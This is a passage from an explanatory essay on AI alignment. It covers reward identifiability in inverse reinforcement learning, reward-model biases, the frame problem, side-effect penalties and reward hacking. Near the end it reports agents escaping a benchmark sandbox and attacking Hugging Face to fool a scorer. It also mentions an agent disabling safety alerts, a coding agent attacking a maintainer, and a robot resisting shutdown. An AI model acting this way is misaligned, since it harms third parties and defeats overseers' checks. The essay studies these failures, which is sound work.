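Excluding the zero reward still leaves far too many others. Suppose a commuter can take the left path, which leads to a park, or the right path, which leads to the high street, and can walk on to work from either. She always goes left. Two reward functions that fit her behaviour, with γ = 0.9, are:

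| Step | Reward function A | Reward function B |
|---|---|---|
| Left path to the park | 3 | −6 |
| Park to work | 0 | 10 |
| Right path to the high street | 2 | 2 |
| High street to work | 0 | 0 |
| Total going left | 3 | −6 + 0.9 × 10 = 3 |
| Total going right | 2 | 2 |

Under A, she enjoys the left path, while under B she dislikes it but puts up with it because leaving the park is such a relief.

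To get B from A, we add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from a place s to a place s′, where γ is the discount factor (0.9 here) and Φ can assign any number to each place. Here Φ is −10 for the park and zero everywhere else. The reward for entering the park changes by 0.9 × (−10) = −9, and the reward for leaving changes by +10, which is worth 9 after discounting, so the changes cancel. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that adding such a "shaping" term never alters which policy is best. Apart from multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, it is the only change that preserves the best policy in every environment.

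More observations of the same commute won't help. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows this for people whose choices are partly random, however much data the learner has. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to a much wider class of environments. The problem of recovering human values from behaviour therefore fails Hadamard's uniqueness condition.

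### When the ambiguity does no harm

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward function is for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly which reward functions each common kind of data cannot distinguish, and compares these with the differences that don't matter for each use. If a machine only has to find the best route on the same commute, A and B are equally useful, because both send it left.

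The largest published application seems to be of this tolerant kind. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reports that a Google Maps project inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%. The project makes recommendations largely on the same roads where it observed people.

The ambiguity causes mistakes when the environment changes. Suppose the council reroutes the left path to come out on the high street. Under A, the commuter should still go left, for a reward of 3 against 2. A machine that had learned B, and so assigned the −6 to the path itself, would now predict nothing afterwards to offset it and would send her right. Skalse and colleagues proved a stronger result for reward functions that can depend on where an action happens to lead. Wherever the new environment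 behaves differently from the old one, the data may leave the learned reward essentially unconstrained.

Economists run into this problem because they often want to predict behaviour under policies that nobody has tried. Denmark has taxed new cars heavily for a long time, with little variation, so economists estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax and used them to compute what would happen under a lower one. Rawat and Rust note that only some predictions of this kind are the same under every reward function that fits the observed behaviour. Observing the same person in two sufficiently different environments also helps identify the rewards, and under suitable conditions determines them up to a constant.

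Some researchers now try to recover something weaker than the true reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward function that makes a player respond to an opponent as the real player does. Even this can be impossible when the learner sees only one fixed pair of strategies. This weaker goal also reframes the problem, so the replacement test applies. A reward function that reproduces a player's moves is good enough for predicting the player, but it may not be good enough for looking after the player's interests.

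### Tea, coffee and a minus sign

So far we have assumed that the commuter is good at getting what she wants. Without that assumption, the problem becomes much harder. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divided a person's behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A machine has to infer both from the behaviour alone.

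Take a man who always chooses tea over coffee. At least three accounts fit:

| Account | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lower reward |
| Habit | 0 | 0 | Takes tea, whatever the rewards |

A machine built to please him would bring tea on the first account and coffee on the second, and on the third its choice wouldn't matter. Watching him in more situations can't distinguish the first two accounts, because an anti-rational planner with reversed rewards always acts exactly as a rational planner does with the original rewards. In this respect the problem is worse than shaping. Armstrong and Mindermann compare it to Hume's point that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is".

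When several theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and found that this doesn't select the right account. Inserting two minus signs into a program for the rational account turns it into one for the anti-rational account, so the two programs are almost the same length. The program for the habit account is also short, since it only needs to specify the behaviour and a reward of zero.

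They also argued that the account most people would find sensible is longer than these. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account would have to specify how much of each price came from bias and how much from a liking for chocolate, and a record of the behaviour doesn't contain that information.

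This last step is the weakest, because an account can contain more information than the behaviour and still be the shortest way to generate it. The laws of physics, for example, imply what would have happened if someone had dropped a different stone, which no record of past events contains, and physicists find those laws partly by looking for simple theories. If people do have goals and pursue them imperfectly, the shortest description of what they do might be a program that contains goals and errors. Simplicity would still not rule out the accounts with the minus signs.

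We can rule them out by also assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, which hardly anyone would dispute. But this leaves many accounts in between. A man who says he wants to give up smoking but buys cigarettes every morning may want to stop and be bad at it, or he may want to smoke and be embarrassed about it. To choose between these readings, we need further assumptions about which of his actions are mistakes, which Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions". They point out that people judge one another's wants and failings all the time and often agree, so people must share some of these assumptions. But the judgements also vary between cultures, and a person's view of their own values can change with the order in which they are asked questions.

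### What a 73% preference fixes

Developers of chatbots mostly don't infer rewards from what people do all day. They show people two answers, ask which is better, and train a network called a reward model to predict the replies. The usual assumption is that the chance of preferring a to b depends on the difference in reward:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

If people prefer answer a to answer b 73% of the time, the difference in reward is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. The rewards could be 1 and 0, or 101 and 100, because comparisons between answers determine only the differences between rewards. This is harmless when the machine has to give one of the answers, but the comparisons can't show whether the better answer is any good. Finding that out requires adding an option whose value is known, such as doing nothing. Skalse and colleagues confirm that the missing constant can be determined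 if the comparisons can include an empty course of action, whose reward is zero by definition.

The formula can be partly tested. If people prefer a to b 73% of the time and b to c 73% of the time, the differences add up to about 2, so people should prefer a to c about 88% of the time. If the real figure is 70%, something is wrong with the assumption.

The method depends on people being inconsistent. If they always preferred a to b, the formula would make the difference in reward infinite, and we could learn only the order. An order is not enough when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose we know only that a is better than b and b is better than c. If their rewards are 4, 3 and 0, getting b for certain is better than a coin toss between a and c, which is worth 2 on average. If their rewards are 4, 1 and 0, the coin toss is better. Skalse and colleagues make the general point that noisy comparisons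 contain more information than perfect ones, but only if the noise has exactly the form that the formula assumes.

The minus sign problem also applies to comparisons. The formula used to infer rewards from them assumes that people tend to choose the better answer. If they tend to choose the more confident one, a reward model will score confidence as something they value.

### Small errors, large mistakes

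Hadamard's remaining condition, stability, also fails. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. The measure ignores shaping terms and the overall size of the rewards, since neither affects the order.

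They then asked how wrong the inferred reward could be if the observed behaviour was slightly off. Without limits on which reward functions are possible, none of the usual models of noisy choice can guarantee an error below 1, however small the discrepancy. For example, if the tea drinker now chooses tea 50.1% of the time, and a finite sample puts the figure at 49.9%, the inferred preference is reversed.

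This example suggests the result is less alarming than it sounds. A man who barely prefers tea loses little if the machine brings him coffee. He would lose more if he strongly preferred tea but chose erratically. The theorem covers what can be guaranteed in the worst case, and it doesn't establish how large the errors usually are.

The result about discount rates is harder to dismiss. Suppose a person discounts at 0.98 and the machine assumes 0.99. A shaping term built for 0.99 cancels out only for someone who discounts at 0.99. For a person who discounts at 0.98, every step into a place s′ leaves 0.01 × Φ(s′) uncancelled. If Φ(s′) is 1,000, the leftover 10 would outweigh the commuter's preference for the left path. The behaviour does not limit the size of Φ. Skalse and Abate proved that even the slightest mistake about the discount rate can therefore produce an error of at least 0.5, as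 can the slightest mistake about where actions lead. Published estimates of how people discount the future cover a fairly wide range, so mistakes much larger than 0.01 are likely. By contrast, a mistake about how noisy a person's choices are does not affect the inferred ranking.

Other assumptions can be wrong in more ordinary ways. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of travel research, observes that someone who seems to prefer staying at home may have children to look after or no usable transport. Most methods also assume a person's policy stays fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops this assumption and studies people who are still finding out what they like. For example, a newcomer who tries the right path for a week may be exploring rather than showing a preference for it.

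### Adding what the choices leave out

Inverse reinforcement learning is thus ill posed in the strict sense, as is reconstructing the inside of a chest from voltages on the skin. The standard treatment for that problem is regularisation, which adds a penalty. Researchers have used much the same method to infer rewards for over twenty years, though not always under that name.

One early method picked the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the zero reward, under which all behaviour scores equally. Most researchers later moved to maximum-entropy methods, which assume that people choose a course of action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value. These methods tolerate random mistakes, but they infer the wrong reward when a person makes the same mistake every day.

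Economists often assume that they know the reward for one "anchor" action in every situation, for instance that buying nothing is worth zero. With 10 situations and 3 actions in each, there are 30 rewards to find, but the choice probabilities supply only 20 independent numbers, because the three probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. The anchors supply the other 10. Rawat and Rust warn that the assumption is "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the model still fits the observed behaviour perfectly, and the errors appear only when someone uses the model to predict behaviour under new conditions.

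Newer methods take the missing assumptions from a language model. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, call reward learning "fundamentally ill-posed" and give the example of a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee to a person. Someone demonstrates a curved route. The person may want the mug to stay away from the laptop, or close to the person, or may simply like curves. The robot's situation consists of 19 numbers, which give the positions and angles of the arm, the table, the laptop and the person. A language model reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marks which of the numbers matter. The robot then learns the reward function that makes this sum as small as possible:

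(misfit to the demonstrations) + λ × (penalty for reacting to numbers marked irrelevant)

This has the same form as Tikhonov's method, with a language model's common sense in place of a preference for smooth pictures. It worked up to 15% better than earlier methods that used language, and needed up to 4.7 times less data. The language model answers a small version of the frame problem's relevance question, using a list that somebody had already drawn up, as with Oka's ten facts about a city.

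*GRACE* (2025) uses a language model to write the reward function as readable code. A person can then read the code and notice if it rewards getting out of parks, though the ambiguity remains. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) shows that adding imperfect demonstrators shrinks the set of reward functions that fit the observed behaviour. But extra demonstrators can't exclude the anti-rational account unless one assumes that they are trying to succeed.

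### A prior learned from text

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about what people want, including remarks such as "he meant to stop smoking but couldn't". Such remarks contain the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann said could not come from behaviour alone. Writing is also behaviour, and a consistent liar could have written the same sentences. But if we assume that people mostly mean what they write, a model has a great deal of evidence about what they want, and it will give little weight to the possibility that a man who always orders tea hates it. For everyday requests, the ambiguity probably matters very little.

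The problem hasn't gone away, though, because what a model learned in pretraining also affects cases that the comparisons don't settle. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models built on two families of language model, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a reward model based on Gemma rated versions of "Love" highest, while one based on Llama rated "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons.

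Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models that differed only in their starting model. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed for the first third of training and then held steady. With around 100,000, it became much smaller. A third family, Qwen, remained different from the other two even after 100,000 comparisons. A pair that another team had trained by a different method on more than 630,000 comparisons still showed a striking gap.

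Love and freedom are both respectable answers, and single words are a crude test of values. The team's own reward models were also small. But in a separate comparison of the underlying language models, the difference generally grew with size, up to 70 billion parameters. None of the developers had decided that their product should favour freedom over love. An engineer in medical imaging chooses the penalty and can write it down, but here the penalty came with the starting model.

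Engineers can check how much an image depends on the penalty by reconstructing it with a different one. Developers can do something similar by training reward models from several starting models on the same comparisons. Where the reward models disagree, the comparisons did not determine the result, but agreement could come from either the comparisons or an assumption that the starting models all learned from much the same text.

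## Is alignment the frame problem again?

Someone who tells a robot to fetch coffee doesn't usually mention the vase in the hall. The robot is supposed to leave the vase alone, much as the 1969 program was supposed to conclude that the other person was still at home. Several AI researchers have noted the resemblance, mostly in a sentence or a footnote. Michael Cannon and Austin Spizzirri each build a whole argument on it, but with different versions of the frame problem in mind.

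### A machine of our own kind

Cannon's *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* starts with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and whose food then turned to gold too. Similarly, an AI system told to solve climate change might do so by eliminating people. Cannon describes such cases as solving the problem without solving the relevant problem. He takes the frame problem broadly, as the question of how to specify what is relevant in a given context, and calls this "all but identical" with alignment. He then restates alignment as "how do we make relevant to AI what is relevant to humans?"

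Cannon thinks most researchers try to prevent a Midas disaster by stating the goal better. He includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who proposes machines that start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from people's choices. Cannon accepts that such a machine would be cautious but doubts that it would necessarily come to understand more.

His alternative comes from enactivism, a school of cognitive science that traces the mind back to the way living things keep themselves alive. A cell has to hold on to some substances and expel others, so from the beginning some things matter to it and others don't. Cannon's first argument runs:

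1. What an entity values is a function of what is relevant to it.
2. What is relevant to it is a function of the kind of being it is.
3. Therefore what it values is a function of the kind of being it is.

His second argument adds the premise that beings of a similar kind will share values. He concludes that an AI system similar enough to humans would share ours. To be that similar, it would need a body, physical and social surroundings, tools that extend its reach, and something like the precarious existence of a living thing.

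If a function gives exactly one output for each input, both premises of the first argument are false. A burglar and a householder find the same things relevant (the lock, the back window, the dog) but want opposite outcomes. The kind of being doesn't settle what is relevant either, since the bare patch of shelf matters to a robot cleaning the cupboard but not to an identical robot making tea. Cannon may only mean that a being's nature influences what it notices, which in turn influences what it values. That is plausible, but it doesn't imply that similar beings will have the same values. The second argument also needs something like Hadamard's stability condition, that a small difference in the being makes only a small difference in its values. Cannon gives no reason to expect this.

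He concedes that similarity guarantees nothing, because humans are very alike and have still built nuclear weapons to use on one another. Shared values can even cause conflict, as when two people who both value their own survival fight over the last place in a lifeboat. This is a particular problem for enactivism, which grounds relevance in an organism's concern to keep itself going. Russell worried that a coffee-fetching robot would resist being switched off because it couldn't fetch coffee afterwards. A robot built to Cannon's design would have a reason to resist even without a task, because it would be concerned to keep itself going.

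A body might still help a machine notice some things, such as the danger of a hot drink near a toddler. But language models sort relevant from irrelevant facts fairly well without one, as in Oka's test with the visitor to the library. Cannon also sees a drawback in his proposal, since a machine more like us would lose some of the advantages of a tireless machine.

### When "consent" splits in two

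*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that any fixed encoding of a machine's values, whether a reward function, a list of written principles or a model of people's preferences, will fail to fit the situations that AI systems themselves create. Spizzirri calls this the "extended frame problem".

Developers train a system to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. The system becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer. "Transparency" could now mean a clear explanation or a faithful one, and the encoding doesn't distinguish them.

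In the other example, developers train an assistant to get its users' consent, meaning their explicit approval, before it does anything important. Users come to rely on it and grow fond of it, and they approve things they would have refused a stranger. Their approval may no longer reflect a free choice, which was the reason for asking for it.

Spizzirri holds that in each case the distinction did not exist when the developers wrote the encoding, so more data of the old kind could not have helped. This is doubtful, because the ordinary concepts already allowed for both distinctions. Nineteenth-century courts set aside gifts made under the undue influence of a trusted adviser, and psychologists have known since the 1970s that people sincerely give wrong explanations of their own choices. The failure was in the encoding, which replaced each concept with a sign that was easy to check.

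The weaker claim that nobody can write in every distinction beforehand still holds. Reiter's colour axiom is a close precedent, since it was correct until someone added dipping things in paint to the list of actions. Spizzirri's examples are of this kind, and have little to do with Dennett's robots, which already had the fact they needed.

Spizzirri combines this difficulty with two older ones. Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" means that records of what people chose don't establish what they ought to choose. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, so no single scale can rank every outcome. Spizzirri thinks there are partial remedies for each difficulty, and that they get in each other's way:

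- Collecting richer data about people's choices is a remedy for Hume's gap, but if Berlin is right the data will contain conflicts that nothing in them resolves.
- Keeping several objectives side by side, without ranking them, is a remedy for pluralism, but the objectives change their meaning as the system changes the world.
- Continuing to collect data is a remedy for change, but people express the new data in the old concepts.

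He attributes the fault to closure, the point at which a specification can no longer be revised by what happens under it. Retraining a system every hour would not be enough for him, because the target stays fixed between updates. A system is open only if its own operation can revise both its objective and the concepts it uses to understand that objective.

This seems too strict. If the meaning of consent shifts over months, an hourly revision is fast enough. It also isn't clear why the machine has to make the revision. When someone adds dipping to Reiter's list, the designer rewrites the axiom, and developers can likewise rewrite a list of principles if they notice the change in time. In the consent example, they may be better placed to notice than the machine, because an assistant that updated its idea of consent from its users would be learning from people who already trusted it too much.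 Spizzirri acknowledges that open systems could drift or be manipulated, and that nobody knows whether people can supervise such a system without closing it again.

Spizzirri's claims became more modest between versions. In the first, from December 2025, he presented an impossibility result: specifying the content of values "cannot produce robust alignment", and no method of that type could escape the trap. In the revision of April 2026, he calls fixed specification "insufficient" by itself, allows that it is often adequate for narrow and supervised tools, and describes the prediction that closed systems will fail as "an empirical wager, not a logical certainty". The later version is easier to defend, but it drops the claim that would have shown alignment, as most researchers pursue it, to be hopeless. He considers the strongest objection to be that "open specification" may be only a placeholder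 for a solution, and he leaves the answer to later papers.

### The vase in the hall

Research on side effects offers a closer and more technical parallel. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined a robot that earns a reward for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its path. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it. But the robot could also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such side effect. In a footnote, they wrote that the difficulty "seems related to the frame problem".

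One remedy is to penalise change in general. The robot tries to maximise

R(s) − β × d(s, baseline)

where R(s) is the reward for the task in state s, the baseline is the state the world would be in if the robot left it undisturbed, d measures how far s is from that baseline, and β sets how heavily the difference counts.

Suppose the coffee is worth 10 points and each step subtracts 1. The direct route takes 4 steps and goes through the vase, while the way round takes 6. Fetching coffee uses up beans and moves a cup, so it counts as a change of 0.4 however the robot does it. Breaking the vase adds 1 to that change.

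| Plan | R | d | Total if β = 1 | Total if β = 5 | Total if β = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go through the vase | 6 | 1.4 | 4.6 | −1 | −10.8 |
| Go round it | 4 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 2 | −0.8 |

With β at 1 the robot breaks the vase, at 5 it goes round the vase, and at 12 it stays where it is. Any value between 2 and 10 gives the right behaviour. If fetching coffee counted as a change of 2 instead of 0.4, no value of β would. In that case, a designer who gradually lowered β from a high, safe value would see the robot go straight from doing nothing to breaking the vase. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) warn of this jump in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*.

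The penalty does for goals what the common sense law of inertia did for beliefs. Logicians assumed by default that a fact stays as it is unless something is known to change it, and the penalty gives the robot the default that a fact *should* stay as it is unless the task requires a change. In both cases one general rule replaces a list that nobody could finish. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) borrows the logicians' vocabulary, using "frame properties" for the things a reward function fails to protect.

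### Sushi, and a vase on a conveyor belt

The penalty also failed in a similar way to McCarthy's circumscription, which minimized abnormality but allowed an unwanted solution in which the gun unloaded itself. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) found that robots in small simulated worlds also minimized change in unwanted ways.

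If the baseline is the robot's starting state, the robot resists changes that people make. In one of these worlds, a dish of sushi travels along a belt towards a customer. Eating it would be irreversible, so the robot takes it off the belt.

If the baseline is what would have happened had the robot never acted, the robot leaves the sushi alone. But if a vase is about to fall off the end of the belt and the robot is rewarded for rescuing it, the robot lifts the vase off, collects the reward and puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the robot had never acted.

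Comparing each action with doing nothing at that one moment removes both faults, but it creates a new one when doing nothing is dangerous. A car on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, so this baseline doesn't penalize the car for any damage the crash would have done.

Undoing one's own work isn't always bad, either. A robot that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again, or the wind may knock over a vase inside. Lindner and colleagues say the door differs from the belt in purpose. The robot opened the door only as a means to go shopping, but it rescued the vase in order to keep it unbroken. The formula contains no information about purposes, and Lindner and colleagues considered the problem unsolved in 2021.

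### Fridgeons with a price

The choice of d causes more trouble than the choice of baseline. One early measure penalized the robot only for losing the ability to get back to the baseline, so breaking one vase got the same penalty as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability*, which averages how much harder the robot has made it to reach each possible state. With three vases that the robot can break but not mend, there are eight possible arrangements, and at first it can reach all of them. Breaking one vase leaves four within reach, a loss of a half, and breaking all three leaves only one, a loss of seven eighths.

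The measure still depends on what the designer counts as a state. Fodor's fridgeons, the particles that exist while his refrigerator is on, showed that the number of things an action changes depends on which properties one records. Suppose the designer uses the simplest possible d, the number of recorded facts that have changed, and records whether the vase is whole and whether anyone has trodden on each floor tile. The direct route changes five facts (four tiles and the vase), while the way round changes six (all tiles). The penalty is now lower for breaking the vase, and raising β widens the gap. The designer can't permanently exclude the facts about tiles, because they matter a great deal on a freshly varnished floor.

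Fridgeons make alignment harder than the 1969 problem in one respect. For the logicians, they were mostly harmless, since they only led a program to some extra conclusions that were true but useless. A penalty, however, applies to the sum of the useless and useful changes.

Several researchers found the same difficulty without mentioning Fodor. Amodei and colleagues observed that a spinning fan counts as constant or as constantly changing, depending on how one measures distance. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant where the penalty depends on the mass of waste, so the controller may choose to produce a small amount of poison rather than a larger amount of oxygen. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) repeat a case in which a machine expects its actions to unbalance the Earth slightly and so shift the planets' orbits significantly within a billion years. Killing everyone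 on Earth would displace a trivial amount of mass by comparison.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, tried to get round this by using billions of unrelated measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of one of Jupiter's moons and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. No single measurement has to matter to anyone. They hoped that a machine couldn't take over the world without disturbing some of them. That might catch a takeover, but it would miss the vase, which has no effect on measurements like these.

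### Reading the room

Shah and colleagues tried to infer the missing information from the state of the room. If Alice has been living in a house and the vase in the hall is still whole, she has probably been walking round it. Their robot considers reward functions that Alice might have had, simulates how she would have behaved under each, and favours those that make the present state of the house likely. The robot would not be misled by the tiles, because Alice stepped on them herself.

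In one test, a toy train was running round a track. A robot with a simple penalty for any departure from the starting state immediately stepped on the train to keep it in the same place. Relative reachability avoided this because a broken train can't be mended. In a harder test, the train would stop unless someone gave it a new battery, and both penalties counted using the battery as damage. Shah and colleagues' robot inferred from the missing battery and the running train that Alice wanted the train to run, so it replaced the battery.

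The method failed when a vase stood in a part of the room that Alice had no reason to cross. The vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so the robot couldn't infer her preference from its survival and walked through it. The method also relied on a list of features that the researchers had written by hand. Like other ways of inferring values from behaviour, it can't always distinguish between two explanations. For example, it could barely distinguish a wish for a running train from a dislike of batteries.

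Later reviews have mostly confirmed that d has to include some idea of value. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) says that an agent must understand the value of everything around it, including the things its reward function ignores. Lindner and colleagues called specifying that value an open problem, and two years later Naiff and Goel still thought that measuring impact required specifying what is relevant to people. "Change as little as possible" was originally attractive because it would be easier to write down than human values, and this requirement removes much of that advantage. Hanks and McDermott had similarly complained that researchers using circumscription had to know the sensible conclusions first.

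Language models now supply a rough idea of value that nobody had to write. Hwang and colleagues' robot arm, for example, used one to decide which of 19 numbers mattered. The ordinary writing used to train such a model mentions plenty of vases and reflects the fact that people seldom mind if someone steps on their tiles. But the side effects have changed too. The OpenAI agent that switched off its safety alerts so that it would send no messages had altered a setting that someone could presumably switch back on. A measure that counts only irreversible changes would score that close to zero, even though it mattered more than a broken vase.

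### Knowing what matters and being moved by it

Dennett's three robots all had the right aim, which was to get the battery out of the room intact. Nobody in the debate about them worried that a robot might realise the bomb was on the wagon and not care. The frame problem is solved once a machine can pick out what is relevant to its task, but an alignment researcher still has to ask what the machine will do with that knowledge.

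The penalty formula separates the two questions. A good d represents what matters to people and how much, and β determines how strongly this affects the robot's actions. If β is zero, a robot with a perfect d will walk through the vase even though it knows exactly how much the vase matters to its owner. If β is negative, the robot will go out of its way to break the things people care about most. A blackmailer needs a very good d, and the coding agent that attacked a maintainer's reputation to get its contribution accepted also needed one, to a lesser degree.

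Cannon's phrase "relevant to AI" could mean that the machine takes something into account or that it cares about it. In the first sense, the burglar shows that shared relevance doesn't produce shared values. In the second, shared relevance would contribute a lot to alignment, but it is no longer what the frame problem was about. Spizzirri draws this distinction himself, borrowing an account of moral agency that requires an agent both to recognise moral reasons and to react to them. He admits that he has no test for telling a system that does so from a good imitation.

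An enactivist could reply that the distinction is artificial. A hungry animal doesn't first establish that something is food and then look for a motive to eat it, and Dreyfus thought of skilled action in much the same way. This may well be right about things that matter to the animal itself. But alignment concerns what matters to somebody else, and an agent can often recognize that without being motivated to promote it. A good poker player, for example, knows what her opponent is hoping for and tries to prevent it.

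How much alignment overlaps with the frame problem depends on the definition of alignment. A robot that breaks a vase because it never noticed it, or didn't know that anyone valued it, is in the same position as the assistant who bought apples. Under Christiano's definition the robot is aligned, so the relevance version of the frame problem falls outside alignment, whereas under Korinek and Balwit's it is misaligned, so finding what matters is a large part of alignment.

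The two parts also need different evidence. We can learn a good deal about a machine's d by asking it questions about vases, but to learn its β we have to see what it does when a vase is in its way. Even that evidence may mislead us, because a machine with a good d may also be able to predict what observers hope to see and act accordingly.

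## Does alignment dissolve once machines understand what people mean?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips. It takes over the world's resources to make more of them, and humanity dies out. Many critics have found it odd that a machine clever enough to do this wouldn't realise that nobody wanted it. Any current chatbot would realise this. So perhaps alignment was only a problem for machines that follow a written goal literally, and it went away when developers began training machines on human language.

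### Do what I mean

In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (2022), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls learning to program on a machine with a command called DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean". When she typed it after an error, the machine would try to work out what she had intended, often successfully. She describes alignment as a larger version of the same task. In one of her examples, a programmer wanted his Roomba vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture. He connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised knocks to the front bumper, and the Roomba began driving backwards.

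The programmer had to turn what he wanted into a score, and the Roomba was guided only by that score. A language model can be told what he wants in his own words, and can infer most of what he left unsaid. If bad scores were the only problem, a machine that doesn't need a score should avoid it.

Pinker had made a similar argument in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He thought it contradictory to imagine a machine brilliant enough to take over the world but foolish enough to do so through a misunderstanding, because working out what a speaker means is part of being intelligent. In 2023 the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini made a more specific case for "language agents", programs that plan with a language model and store their goals, beliefs and plans as English sentences. The agent's owner can read its plans and doesn't have to design a reward function, which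 removes the risk of designing a bad one. They concluded that language agents reduce the risk of catastrophe, but did not claim that the risk disappears.

Mitchell also doubted that anyone could build a superintelligent machine and then insert a goal into it. In people, intelligence is connected to values and a social upbringing, and she expected a generally intelligent machine would have to develop its goals similarly. But she still considered alignment a problem. Machines first had to grasp humanlike concepts, such as when to temper the truth to avoid insulting someone, and in 2022 she called getting them to do so the most important open problem in AI.

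Language models now handle that kind of distinction well in everyday conversation. We can therefore check whether misbehaviour went away when the misunderstandings did.

### What Bostrom's machine knew

Bostrom had an answer to Pinker's objection in the same book. He imagined a machine with the goal of making people happy, which implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. The machine may well understand that its programmers didn't mean this, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what its programmers meant. This is no more contradictory than a tax lawyer knowing exactly what Parliament intended and looking for a way round it.

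In a passage that Mitchell quotes, Stuart Russell instead attributed the danger to people's "imperfect ability to specify human preferences completely and correctly". The argument from understanding is stronger against this version, since an imperfect instruction does little harm if the machine goes by what people meant. By the identity test, then, the argument counts against the worry about badly written goals but does little to weaken the worry about a machine that knows what people want and pursues something else.

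Developers have some direct experience of whether intelligence brings suitable goals with it. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, remarks in a footnote to *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that it would be "pretty easy" to make an equally smart but evil version of the company's model Claude. Mitchell could fairly attribute the difference in goals to upbringing, but if the same intelligence can go with either set of goals, someone still has to get the upbringing right.

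### The score comes back

The argument from understanding resembles Brooks's claim that the frame problem arose only for robots that stored a description of the world. The problem returned once his robot Toto needed a map, which raises the question of what happened when developers gave language models bigger tasks.

A model trained only to predict text has no score to maximize after training. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, argues that such training should produce a predictor rather than an agent with its own aims. He put the chance of a catastrophe from this kind of training at 5–10% in early 2024 and had lowered it to 1–5% by late 2025.

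But developers wanted models that could finish long jobs, so they added reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results. An automatic check often decides whether a result counts, and the model can fool it, as in the Roomba example. A person may give a language agent its goal in plain English, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini described, but training has already rewarded the model for passing thousands of checks that the instruction doesn't mention.

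*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a large group of OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark left the closed environment they had to stay in and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. The agents could have explained what a benchmark is for, but they still behaved like the literal-minded machines of the older stories.

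On the independence test, the difficulty has therefore arisen under two quite different designs, one with a hand-written score and one with a model trained on language, but both used rewards. *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* claims that all approaches to alignment share one stumbling block, which its title identifies as making reinforcement learning (RL) robust. If that is right, a machine not trained by reward might avoid the difficulty, but it would have to be able to do the same work. The difficulty also arises among people, since teachers can understand what schooling is for and still drill their pupils on last year's exam questions.

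### Cheating by machines that can read the rules

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking tasks in a simulated environment, where they must find a hidden string of letters and numbers. Each task has rules about what the model may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, counts it as cheating when a model breaks those rules or leaves the scope of the task to reach the goal by a shortcut. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. A language model reviewed the full record of each attempt for cheating, and staff checked its judgments against examples of cheating that people had found.

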